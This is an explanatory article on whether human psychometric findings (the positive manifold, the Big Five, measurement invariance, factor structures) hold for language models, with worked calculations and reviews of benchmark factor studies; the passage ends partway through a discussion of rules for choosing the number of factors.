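# When Correlations and Factor Structures Found in People Hold for Machine Learning Systems

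## What does it mean for a human correlation to hold for machines?

Psychologists have spent more than a century charting how human abilities and habits vary together. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and they also tend to do better at school and at work. People's descriptions of their own personalities sort into five broad groups. Researchers now give similar tests to artificial intelligence systems, so it matters which of these patterns still hold for machines. An employer who knows a candidate's reasoning score can make a fair guess at skills nobody tested. If the same relations held among AI systems, a few test results would support similar guesses about them. Otherwise, the guesses could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

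Most of the evidence concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that developers fit to huge quantities of text until the network can continue a passage or answer a question. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school arithmetic word problems. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reproduce an item about a family of 180 children, with boys and girls in the ratio 5 to 7, in which the boys share $3,900 (each gets $52). A model's score is the percentage of items it gets right. A table of models' benchmark scores has the same form as a table of pupils' exam scores, so researchers can run the same statistics on both, but the results don't necessarily mean the same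 thing.

### A correlation belongs to a population

A correlation, written r, is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two scores go together across a group of individuals. To compute it, we find how far each individual is above or below the group average on each test, in units of the group's typical spread on that test. We then multiply each individual's two values and average the products over the group. If people with above-average vocabularies are mostly above average at arithmetic too, most of the products are positive and so is r.

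Both the average and the spread come from the group, which statisticians call the population. A single person has a vocabulary score and an arithmetic score but no correlation between them. The value of r can also change with the population. Professional mathematicians, for example, would nearly all get full marks in arithmetic, leaving little variation in their arithmetic scores to correlate with vocabulary.

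A correlation across people may not describe what goes on inside each of them. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, repeat a counterexample of Hamaker's. Across people, typing speed and typing errors correlate negatively, because practised typists are both faster and more accurate. Within one person the correlation is positive, because people make more mistakes when they type faster than usual.

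Fisher and his co-authors then checked how common such gaps are, using six studies that had measured the same people many times. In one, 78 people rated their feelings and behaviour four times a day for 30 days. Fear and the avoidance of activities correlated at 0.46 across people but at only 0.23, on average, within a person, and individual values varied widely around that average. In four of the nine comparisons, the average correlations at the two levels matched fairly well, but a match can't be assumed without checking.

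In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for group results to hold for individuals: every individual must follow the same statistical model, and that model must stay constant over time. In brain scans of more than 4,000 children and adolescents, they found links between brain activity and self-control that had opposite signs at the group and individual levels.

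The same gap can occur with machines. Across many models, high mathematics scores might go with high reading scores. But if one model takes both tests a hundred times, the runs with slightly better mathematics scores may have no better reading scores, because the small differences between runs may be due to chance. The population here is the runs of one model, and its correlation is separate from the correlation across models.

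What counts as an individual is also less obvious for machines. Ilić and Gignac started from 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, many of them slight variations on one another. They removed near-copies and models that had since disappeared from the site, which left 591 for their main analysis, though two larger selections gave very similar results. They collected the data in March 2024, and the median model had about 7 billion parameters, so their figures describe fairly small models of an earlier generation.

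### Factors and loadings

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on quite different mental tests all correlated positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. It has held up so well that *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) opens by treating it as settled fact. The average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to the literature that Ilić and Gignac cite.

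Factor analysis explains many correlations by a few latent variables, which are inferred from the scores because nobody observes them directly. In the simplest version, each test score is a common factor multiplied by the test's loading, plus a remainder that belongs to that test alone. The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. With standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.45, each test has a loading of about 0.67, the square root of 0.45.

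The general factor, called g in people, is the factor on which all the tests in a battery load. It typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance (spread) in test performance in human samples. Psychologists place broad abilities below it, such as reasoning with unfamiliar problems, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, and narrower skills below those. The factor structure consists of the number of factors, the loadings, and the relations among the factors.

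g might depend on which tests are used to measure it. Johnson and colleagues took the scores of 436 adults on 42 tests from three batteries, which different groups had built on different ideas of what ability is, and extracted a general factor from each battery. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. This is better evidence than agreement between several methods of extracting g from a single battery. The paper points out that such agreement is close to automatic, because a theorem Wilks published in 1938 shows that two weighted sums of many positively correlated scores will correlate near 1 as long as all the weights are positive. The same caution applies when two ways of averaging the same set of AI benchmarks produce matching rankings.

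Personality answers have a different structure. In a typical questionnaire, people rate how well short statements describe them, such as "I talk easily to strangers" or "I worry a lot". The answers fall into five groups, known as the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and no single factor covers all the statements. The statement about strangers loads heavily on extraversion and only weakly on the other four factors.

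These factors, too, describe how people differ from one another. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* criticises psychologists for using them to study how a single person functions and develops. When Molenaar and Campbell factor-analysed repeated Big Five answers from single individuals, the results conflicted with those for the group. *Person, Population, Mechanism*, a review of the field's methods, cites these results as evidence that findings across people may not hold for an individual.

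### How much of the variance is "general"?

Papers on the general factor usually report it as a percentage, and the percentage is easy to misread. A short calculation helps. Take k tests, standardise them so that each has a variance of 1, and suppose that every pair correlates at the same positive value r. The total variance is k. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variance as any one such sum can. With equal correlations it weights all the tests equally, and its variance is the sum of any row of the correlation table: a 1 for the test's correlation with itself, plus r for each of the k − 1 others. Its share of the total is therefore

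(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Twelve tests at r = 0.45 give 5.95/12, or about 50%. At r = 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found among their twelve tests for language models, the share is 9.03/12, or about 75%. The number of tests matters too:

| Correlation between tests | 4 tests | 12 tests | 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.45 | 59% | 50% | 46% |
| 0.73 | 80% | 75% | 74% |

Even when four tests are unrelated, the first component accounts for a quarter of the variance, so small batteries make the general component look stronger than it is. The formula assumes that all correlations are equal, which real ones never are. Using their average gives a lower limit on the first component's share of the variance, because the component can weight the tests unequally to capture more.

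The formula fits real data well. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed four benchmarks over successive periods. For average correlations of 0.72, 0.90 and 0.73, he reports shares of 79%, 92% and 80%, all within a point of the formula. In his latest period, the average correlation is 0.43 and the reported share is 64%, while the formula gives 57%. This gap suggests that the correlations are uneven, though it is hard to say much with only four models in that period.

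A factor differs slightly from a principal component. The component is a sum of whole test scores, so it includes some of the variance specific to each test, which a factor leaves out. In the example with r = 0.45, the common factor explains 45% of the total variance and the first component about 50%. The same factor explains 100% of the common variance, the part that the tests share, because nothing else in the example makes them correlate.

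Ilić and Gignac's general factor accounts for 65.6% of the total variance, calculated as the mean of the twelve squared loadings. This is lower than the 75% from the formula partly because their model has a second, narrower factor for knowledge and reading, which accounts for some of the shared variance. Krakauer calls their figure consistent with his own 90% for five benchmarks. The two may be consistent, but his figure is for a principal component on a much smaller battery and would be higher anyway.

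### Four things "it transfers" can mean

Someone who says that a human correlation transfers to language models might mean that the correlation has the same sign and about the same size, that the factor structure is the same, that the score predicts the same outcomes outside the test, or that the correlation has the same cause. Researchers can easily produce evidence for one of these claims and then write as if they had shown another.

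A correlation found in people can even have the opposite sign in models. Questionnaires often include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper on cultural values, cites a comparison by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models with human samples on 29 psychological questionnaires. Average answers to the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people and at +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Response bias, such as a tendency to answer "agree" whatever the statement, accounted for 81 to 90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9 to 16% in people's.

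The size of a correlation is harder to compare between people and models than its sign, because random error in a test pulls correlations towards zero. The benchmark scores that Ilić and Gignac used had a median reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no random error. They say the usual reliability for subtests of a standard human intelligence test is perhaps 0.75 to 0.80. Some of the gap between the correlations of 0.73 in models and 0.45 to 0.50 in people could therefore come from the higher reliability of the models' scores.

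Two sets of test scores can have the same average correlation but different factor structures, although the structures must match if every individual correlation does. Suppose four tests all correlate at 0.45, while another four form two pairs, with correlations of 0.95 within each pair and 0.20 between pairs. In both sets, the average correlation is 0.45 and the first component explains 59% of the variance. But the second component explains 14% in the first set and 39% in the second, which clearly measures two abilities. Something like this happened with the language models. Their scores all correlated positively, as people's do, but Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor and could recover only one, a blend of knowledge and reading.

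Personality questionnaires offer a similar case. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 test of three models by Dorner and colleagues, in which answers within a scale could be highly consistent even though the human five-factor model fit the data very badly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews later studies that also found a poor fit. It also describes a human values questionnaire that gave incoherent results with models, while an analysis of the models' free-form writing largely reproduced the structure that theory predicts. A missing structure may therefore mean that the questionnaire was the wrong tool.

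Comparing human and machine scores requires measurement invariance as well as a similar factor structure, as *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues. Measurement invariance means that a test relates to its latent variable in the same way in both populations.

A factor structure can also match the human one without predicting anything useful. In people, g is related to outcomes such as job performance and educational attainment. If several developers trained their models on the published questions of twelve benchmarks, some thoroughly and some only a little, scores on all twelve would rise together, and factor analysis could find a strong general factor with loadings like those found in people. That factor would measure how much each developer had trained its model on the questions, and it might predict very little about performance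 on new problems. Krakauer notes that AI laboratories do optimise against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that he considers absent from human testing.

Finally, a score may predict the same outcomes in people and machines for different reasons. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical summary of the correlations among test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause them. Psychologists still dispute whether psychological g exists even in people. Researchers have also reported a general factor in dogs, mice and orangutans, so finding one does not by itself show what mechanism produces it.

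Models also differ from people in how they are made. Most learn from overlapping collections of text. Each generation is built to improve on the last, so later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. Release date could then be a confounder, a third variable that affects two scores and so makes them correlate. For example, benchmark scores might predict usefulness at work only because newer models are better at both.

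For many purposes, the cause of a correlation doesn't matter. A buyer guessing a new model's reading score from its mathematics score needs only the correlation and some reason to think the new model resembles those already measured. A developer who gives an existing model extra mathematics training in the hope of improving its reading too needs to know the cause. An average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models doesn't establish the cause, because it describes how those models differ from one another, not the effect of changing one of them.

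## How is it tested whether a human measure works the same way in machines?

A questionnaire that measures extraversion in people will also produce a score for a language model, but the score may mean something else. Psychologists have a routine for checking this because they often need to use the same test across countries, sexes or age groups. They take a sample from each population, fit the same equation to both and compare the results, though even the sampling is difficult with machines.

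### Who counts as a test-taker?

In a study of people, one person gives one set of answers. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same questionnaire can differ slightly each time. A researcher can also change the model's settings or give it a persona prompt, which is an instruction to answer as a described person. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws an individual. Earlier researchers had treated models both ways.

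The choice of test-taker matters because factor analysis works on the differences between test-takers. Separate models differ in size, training data and developer. Versions of one model at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, differ only in how that setting affects their answers. Repeated runs differ by chance, and sometimes hardly at all. Sühr and his co-authors got too little variation from plain repeated runs for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

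Persona prompts produce plenty of variation because the researcher assigns the model different characters. For example, a model might answer as a hundred invented characters, with the shy accountants among them scoring low on extraversion and high on conscientiousness. The resulting correlation would mostly reflect how the model's training text links shyness, accountancy and tidiness. Even if it closely matched the human correlation, we could not infer from it whether less extraverted models are more conscientious.

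Zhicheng Lin's guide *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the unit of analysis, the level at which the researcher wants to draw a conclusion. If the conclusion is about models, twenty runs of one model count as one case, and treating them as twenty participants is a mistake called pseudoreplication. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), for example, gave questionnaires to nine models, five times in each of two languages, for up to 90 observations per trait. That is enough to test whether these nine models differ from one another, but a correlation between two traits across models in general would still rest on nine cases.

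A standard formula shows how much repeated responses are worth. If responses come in clusters of m, and a share ICC (the intraclass correlation) of the variance lies between clusters, dividing the number of responses by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

gives the effective sample size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. With an ICC of 0.171, the divisor was 5.15, so the responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. The clusters there were prompts. When the clusters are models, the loss can be far larger. If 90% of the variance in a study with nine models and ten responses each lay between models, the divisor would be 9.1 and the 90 responses would be worth about ten.

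### Models of one family

Models are generally less independent of one another than people are, because developers make many public models by further training an existing model or merging two of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models that share the Llama-7B architecture and traced them to six models trained from scratch. Related models tend to perform alike. In five families that *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) lists, the average correlation between members ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. Knowing a model's lineage also helps predict its performance. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), predictions from a method that used lineage correlated at 0.72 with models' overall leaderboard performance, compared with 0.46 for the next best method.

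Suppose two tests correlate at r = 0.50 across 21 models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.09 to 0.77. If related models were so alike that each of the six lineages counted as only one observation, the interval would run from −0.52 to 0.93, too wide to show whether the correlation is positive or negative. The correct interval lies somewhere between these two. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies, which deals with the worst cases but can leave more distant relatives in the sample.

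Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

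Shared training text is one likely reason. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that developers train models on similar collections of web pages, and that newer models learn partly from text that older models generated.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at about 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging n forecasts whose errors correlate at ρ is as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the models' number above 1.3.

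These figures describe errors on single questions, not total scores, so they can't be used directly in a study of how two tests correlate. They do suggest that models would still be somewhat dependent if a study sampled only one per company. Lin's guide recommends averaging each model's runs into one score or fitting a multilevel model that represents the clusters explicitly. *AI Cartography* (2026) fits a multilevel model to leaderboard scores, splitting their variance among architecture, contributor, and decisions about tuning and deployment. According to the guide, multilevel models need roughly 20 or more independent machine learning models to give stable estimates, and with fewer than five a researcher can only describe the models tested.

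Researchers also have no agreed list of language models to sample from, and new releases keep changing what a typical model is. A psychologist, by contrast, can define a population as English-speaking adults and recruit from it.

### The measurement equation

Suppose that a researcher has settled on a population. The usual model of a test item is

x = t + lη + e.

Here x is the answer to the item and η (eta) is the test-taker's level of the trait. The loading l is how many points the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept t is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, and e is random error. Measurement invariance means that a person and a model with the same η have the same chances of giving each possible answer.

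Suppose an invented item on a five-point scale has an intercept t of 2 and a loading l of 1 in people, but t = 3.5 and l = 0.2 in models. Ignoring error, a one-point difference in answers corresponds to one unit of the trait between two people, but five units between two models. Comparing a person with a model is also misleading. If both answer 3, the person's trait level is +1 and the model's is −2.5. If both have a trait level of zero, the person answers 2 and the model answers 3.5, so a careless reader would conclude that the model has more of the trait.

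Psychologists test invariance in levels, each of which keeps the requirements of the one before:

| Level | What must match in the two populations | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | The general layout of the traits |
| Metric | The loadings, l | Relations between the trait and other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts, t | Average levels of the trait |
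| Strict | The error variances | Spreads and correlations of the raw scores |

If metric invariance held, a one-point gap would mean the same in people and models. Only scalar invariance would justify saying "this model is more extraverted than the average person". For answers on a short rating scale, the guide calls for a version of scalar invariance that compares thresholds between neighbouring options instead of intercepts.

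These tests need more than one item because a trait has no natural unit. Researchers set the unit, for example by fixing one item's loading at 1 for both people and machines, and then check whether the other items work the same way in both groups. If the chosen item works differently in machines, the check can wrongly identify other items as the ones that differ.

How well an item predicts a trait depends partly on its error variance. In the invented example, suppose the trait has a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The item then correlates with the trait at 0.89 in people but at only 0.37 in models. If the error in models had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the item would correlate with the trait at 0.89 there too. A score can therefore correlate equally strongly with a trait in both populations even though its loading and intercept differ.

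*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper by Sühr et al., reports that the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on openness in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that openness explains 36% of the item's variance in people and about 6% in the model. The difference is large, but these are standardised loadings, which shrink when test-takers differ less on the trait, even if the unstandardised loading is the same. Runs of one model differ very little, and 18 of the 60 items had to be dropped from the analysis because they got the same answer every time. The result shows that the item is a poor measure of differences between runs of GPT-4, but not how well it would measure differences between models.

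### Fitting the equation to two groups

The standard method for checking the levels is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, and software estimates the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. It first fits a model with the same layout to both groups but lets the loadings differ. Then it forces the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, then the error variances. Each step makes the model fit the data slightly worse. A sharp drop in fit suggests that the groups really differ in whatever that step forced to be equal.

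Several indices measure fit. The chi-square statistic, χ², grows with the gap between the observed and predicted figures, but it also grows with the sample size, so large samples reject nearly every model. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the misfit with that of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀).

The zeros mark the baseline model. The degrees of freedom, df, is the number of facts about the data that the model could have got wrong. A perfect fit gives 1, and researchers usually want about 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, and should be below about 0.06 or 0.08.

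Researchers then check how much these indices change from one level to the next. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of problematic AI use, accepts a level if CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) applies a limit of 0.01 to both changes. These limits are conventions, so a result close to one shouldn't be treated as strong evidence either way.

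*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran the whole sequence on questionnaire answers from simulated men and women. CFI was 0.954 for the shared layout, 0.953 with equal loadings, 0.932 with equal intercepts and 0.931 with equal error variances. The drop of 0.021 at equal intercepts exceeds the usual limit, so the scale passes the metric level but fails the scalar one. The paper reports "limited evidence for scalar invariance" but still counts its hypothesis of invariance as supported. A language model simulated both groups, so even a perfect pass would not show whether the scale works the same way for real people.

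*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared humans and machines directly. A digital twin is a language model that receives information about a real person and answers as that person would. The study used a related method, based on networks of items, to check whether the items of a Big Five questionnaire grouped the same way for people and their twins. When the twins received only demographic information, those made with Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b passed this configural test. DeepSeek V4-Flash passed after one openness item was removed, while Qwen 3.5 Plus needed several items removed. When the twins instead received people's results from experiments on reasoning biases, Qwen failed. Whether the questionnaire was invariant thus depended on the model and on the information in the prompt.

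Low variation is a problem here too. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer workplace surveys as simulated respondents. For the median model, the standard deviation of answers to an item was about half that of human answers. Scales that are distinct in people collapsed into a single dimension. Internal consistency, which psychologists often take as a good sign, was higher than in people for 79% of the combinations of model and scale that the paper checked. A scale can therefore be highly consistent in models and still fail the lowest level of invariance.

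### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Many studies of language models skip the equal-parameter tests and compare two columns of loadings. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ. If an item's loading is a in one population and b in the other, then

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²),

with the sums taken over all the items. It runs from −1 to 1, and many researchers read anything above 0.95 as excellent agreement.

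φ is a cosine, so it compares the directions of the two columns of loadings and ignores their lengths. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3 in models give φ = 1, although every loading is half as large in the models. A high φ is therefore evidence of a similar pattern of loadings, but it can't establish metric invariance. Positive loadings also raise φ regardless of the pattern. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 in one group and 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7 in the other still give 0.60, although the strong items in one group are the weak items in the other.

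*semanticfa* (2026) derives factors from the meaning of questionnaire items, without using any answers, and compares them with factors from the answers of 874,434 people. For 50 Big Five items, the mean φ was 0.744, with three factors matching more closely and two matching weakly. A language model could apparently reproduce part of the human five-factor pattern just by responding similarly to items with similar wording.

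Studies differ on how far φ can mislead. Factor analysis produces factors in no fixed order or orientation, so researchers rotate and match them before comparing, and this search can find agreement in noise. *Plausible but Not Valid* concludes that raw φ overstates the match between models and people, and recommends repeating the analysis on shuffled data to see how high φ gets by chance. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people seek advice from chatbots, agrees that nobody has calibrated the usual cut-offs against a distribution of chance results, but in its own data the rotation raised φ by only about 0.001. The size of the problem seems to depend on the data, and repeating the analysis on shuffled data is an easy way to measure it.

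Even a genuine φ near 1 doesn't mean that the factors explain the answers well. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* built a questionnaire for language models and found five factors. When the analysis replaced each model's 15 runs with their average, φ stayed at 0.990 or more for every factor. The paper also repeated the analysis leaving out each of the 17 developer families in turn, and every factor kept a φ of at least 0.90 in 13 of the 17 repeats. Yet the five-factor model had a CFI of 0.646, far below the usual standard, which means the factors left much of the correlation between items unexplained.

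### The nomological network

Invariance concerns the relation between a test and its trait. Psychologists also want to know whether the trait relates to other things as their theory predicts. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called these expected relations a nomological network, and proposed that a trait gets its meaning from its place in the network. In people, for example, reasoning should correlate with working memory. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with the measures they should, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with measures of things that are separate in the theory.

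Freiesleben (2026) proposes a procedure for benchmarks in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Researchers first write down the nomological network, which describes how abilities should relate to each other, starting with the best available theory of human psychology. They then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, and check that independent benchmarks of the same task agree. Next they combine the task results into a reasoning score, compute it for all the models on a leaderboard, and check whether it correlates with measures of other abilities as predicted. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

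The second prediction is harder to meet for language models. Their scores on very different tests already correlate strongly, so a new reasoning benchmark is likely to correlate with almost any other test, and convergent evidence is easy to get. The position paper describes a hypothetical benchmark, "IntelliBench", whose makers claim that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. All of these benchmarks might be measuring model size and the amount of training data.

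When the correlations don't match those the theory predicts, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is reasonable advice for now, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark will never discover that reasoning correlates with different things in machines than in people.

Relations can also change with the wording of a prompt or the kind of task. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that one group of researchers had attributed to GPT models. *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin's review, describes simulations of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority tells the participant to give a learner electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality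 prompt. Under the review's "dual-validity" framework, researchers therefore need evidence that the score measures the trait and that the experiment's manipulation, rather than some detail of the prompt, caused the result.

Under the framework, the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Someone who uses a model to sort texts needs to show accuracy and reliability. A claim that the model has a trait requires evidence about the trait itself, and a claim that it simulates people requires a match with human data as well. A claim that the model explains human thinking also requires evidence about the model's internal processes. Reliability matters for all of these claims because it limits how strongly test scores can correlate with anything else. If scores from repeated testing correlate at only 0.40, the test can't correlate above 0.63, the square root of 0.40, with any outcome.

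### Replace human tests, adapt them, or just predict?

The position paper, first posted in 2025 and revised in May 2026, argues that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and build new ones. It compares the present practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. The paper also argues that a human-like average is weak evidence of a human-like personality. In one human sample, average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. If a questionnaire has as many statements describing the opposite of each trait as describing the trait itself, a program that always gives the same answer will score exactly 3, which is within that range.

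This argument is strongest against the practice of giving a model an unmodified human questionnaire and then reporting its personality. Ruling out human tests altogether would require evidence that invariance fails across many models and instruments, and the paper's worked example covers one version of GPT-4 from 2023. Without such evidence, the claim of invariance is unproven rather than false. New tests would have the same sampling problem, since their makers would have to calibrate them on some population of models. The paper acknowledges this and lists the choice of population among its open questions.

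Lin prefers to adapt human instruments and validate them again. In his guide, he proposes keeping a trait's role in the theory but dropping items that presuppose a body or a life story. He would also replace self-description with choices in concrete scenarios, and reword items so that a model can't simply retrieve familiar answers. Conscientiousness in a model might then mean organised responses and careful attention to instructions. Lin suggests calling this a "response-organization tendency" until someone has shown that it is equivalent to the human trait. Serapio-García and co-authors take a similar approach, checking for example whether neuroticism scores predict negative words in a model's writing. Lin's review also includes a promising test of models' positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words. Scores on this test correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the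 models wrote.

Freiesleben cites the position paper's warning about test items in training data, but still wants to start from theory developed for humans, because people will understand "reasoning" in its ordinary sense whatever a benchmark's makers intend. The position paper would accept a human trait given enough evidence that it applies to machines, so the two views are closer than the paper's title suggests. They differ more over what makes a test valid. The position paper follows Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the trait exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for research on language models and would settle for correlations that fit the theory.

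Researchers who adapt human tests need new evidence for each new family of models, and they need to say in advance what would count as failure. In a given case, the factor structure may well be missing because of a problem with the questionnaire, but if researchers explain every bad result this way, no result could show that the trait is absent.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) goes further and calls invariance tests "trivial and irrelevant" for judging how well models simulate personalities, because even human groups from different cultures often fail them. That is true, but it doesn't make the tests irrelevant. When two cultures fail the scalar test, researchers lose their grounds for comparing the cultures' averages, and the same would apply to comparing people with models.

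A better argument for doing without invariance is that scores can be useful for prediction without it. The position paper discusses the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's defense of benchmarks as a way of ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and his co-authors accept this but add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A score can also track a trait among machines when its loading and intercept differ from the human ones, as the invented item with small errors showed.

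Anyone who uses a score to predict how machines will perform needs outcomes measured on machines, because a correlation found in people is not a substitute. They also need the score to work in roughly the same way across the models they compare. If only one of two models was trained on the benchmark's questions by its developer, a buyer who applies the same prediction formula to both will overrate the model that was trained on them.

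## Do abilities go together across language models as they do across people?

Language models that do well on one test mostly do well on others, a pattern also found in people and called the positive manifold. Beyond that, the resemblance to people is weaker. The general factor is stronger in models than in people, and researchers have struggled to find the separate groups of abilities that psychologists place beneath it. Researchers' estimates of the number of factors range from one to eight.

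Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest of these factor studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They tested 29 models released between May 2020 and January 2023 on 27 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to summarising news articles. Tasks had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other, a little higher than is usual in people. The researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

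Correlations were higher in later samples. Across Ilić and Gignac's 591 models, the correlations among 12 tests averaged 0.73. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten more recent benchmarks, which included tests of programming, competition mathematics and work with long documents. The factor's loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Multiplying the loadings in pairs implies an average correlation of about 0.75. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews an analysis of 77 models by Ruan and co-authors, in which the first principal component of seven benchmarks accounted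 for about 80% of the variance.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and got a very different answer. They report eight factors, which they treat as separate skills, such as understanding long documents, answering specialist questions, and social and ethical judgment.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Factors |
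|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then a revised model | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |

### One factor or eight?

Part of the disagreement comes from the number and content of the tests. Ten tests give too few correlations to estimate the loadings of more than six factors. The 44 benchmarks also include tests of grammar, sentiment and social bias that have no counterpart among the ten.

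The rule for deciding how many factors to keep also matters. Most rules start from the eigenvalues of the correlation table. An eigenvalue is the variance a component accounts for, in units of one test's variance, so a component with an eigenvalue of 3 accounts for as much variance as three tests. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should account for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random scores for the same number of individuals and tests. A cumulative-variance rule adds factors until together they account for a chosen share of the variance. The Hull method stops at the point after which extra factors improve the fit very little.

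Suppose that 44 tests all correlate with each other at 0.7 because of a single common factor. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 43 × 0.7 = 31.1, which is 71% of the total variance of 44, and each of the other 43 eigenvalues is 0.3. With plenty of data, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both correctly keep one factor. A rule that keeps enough factors to explain 85% of the variance would keep 22, because it takes 21 more eigenvalues of 0.3 to reach 37.4. Those 21 extra factors would contain only variance specific to individual tests.

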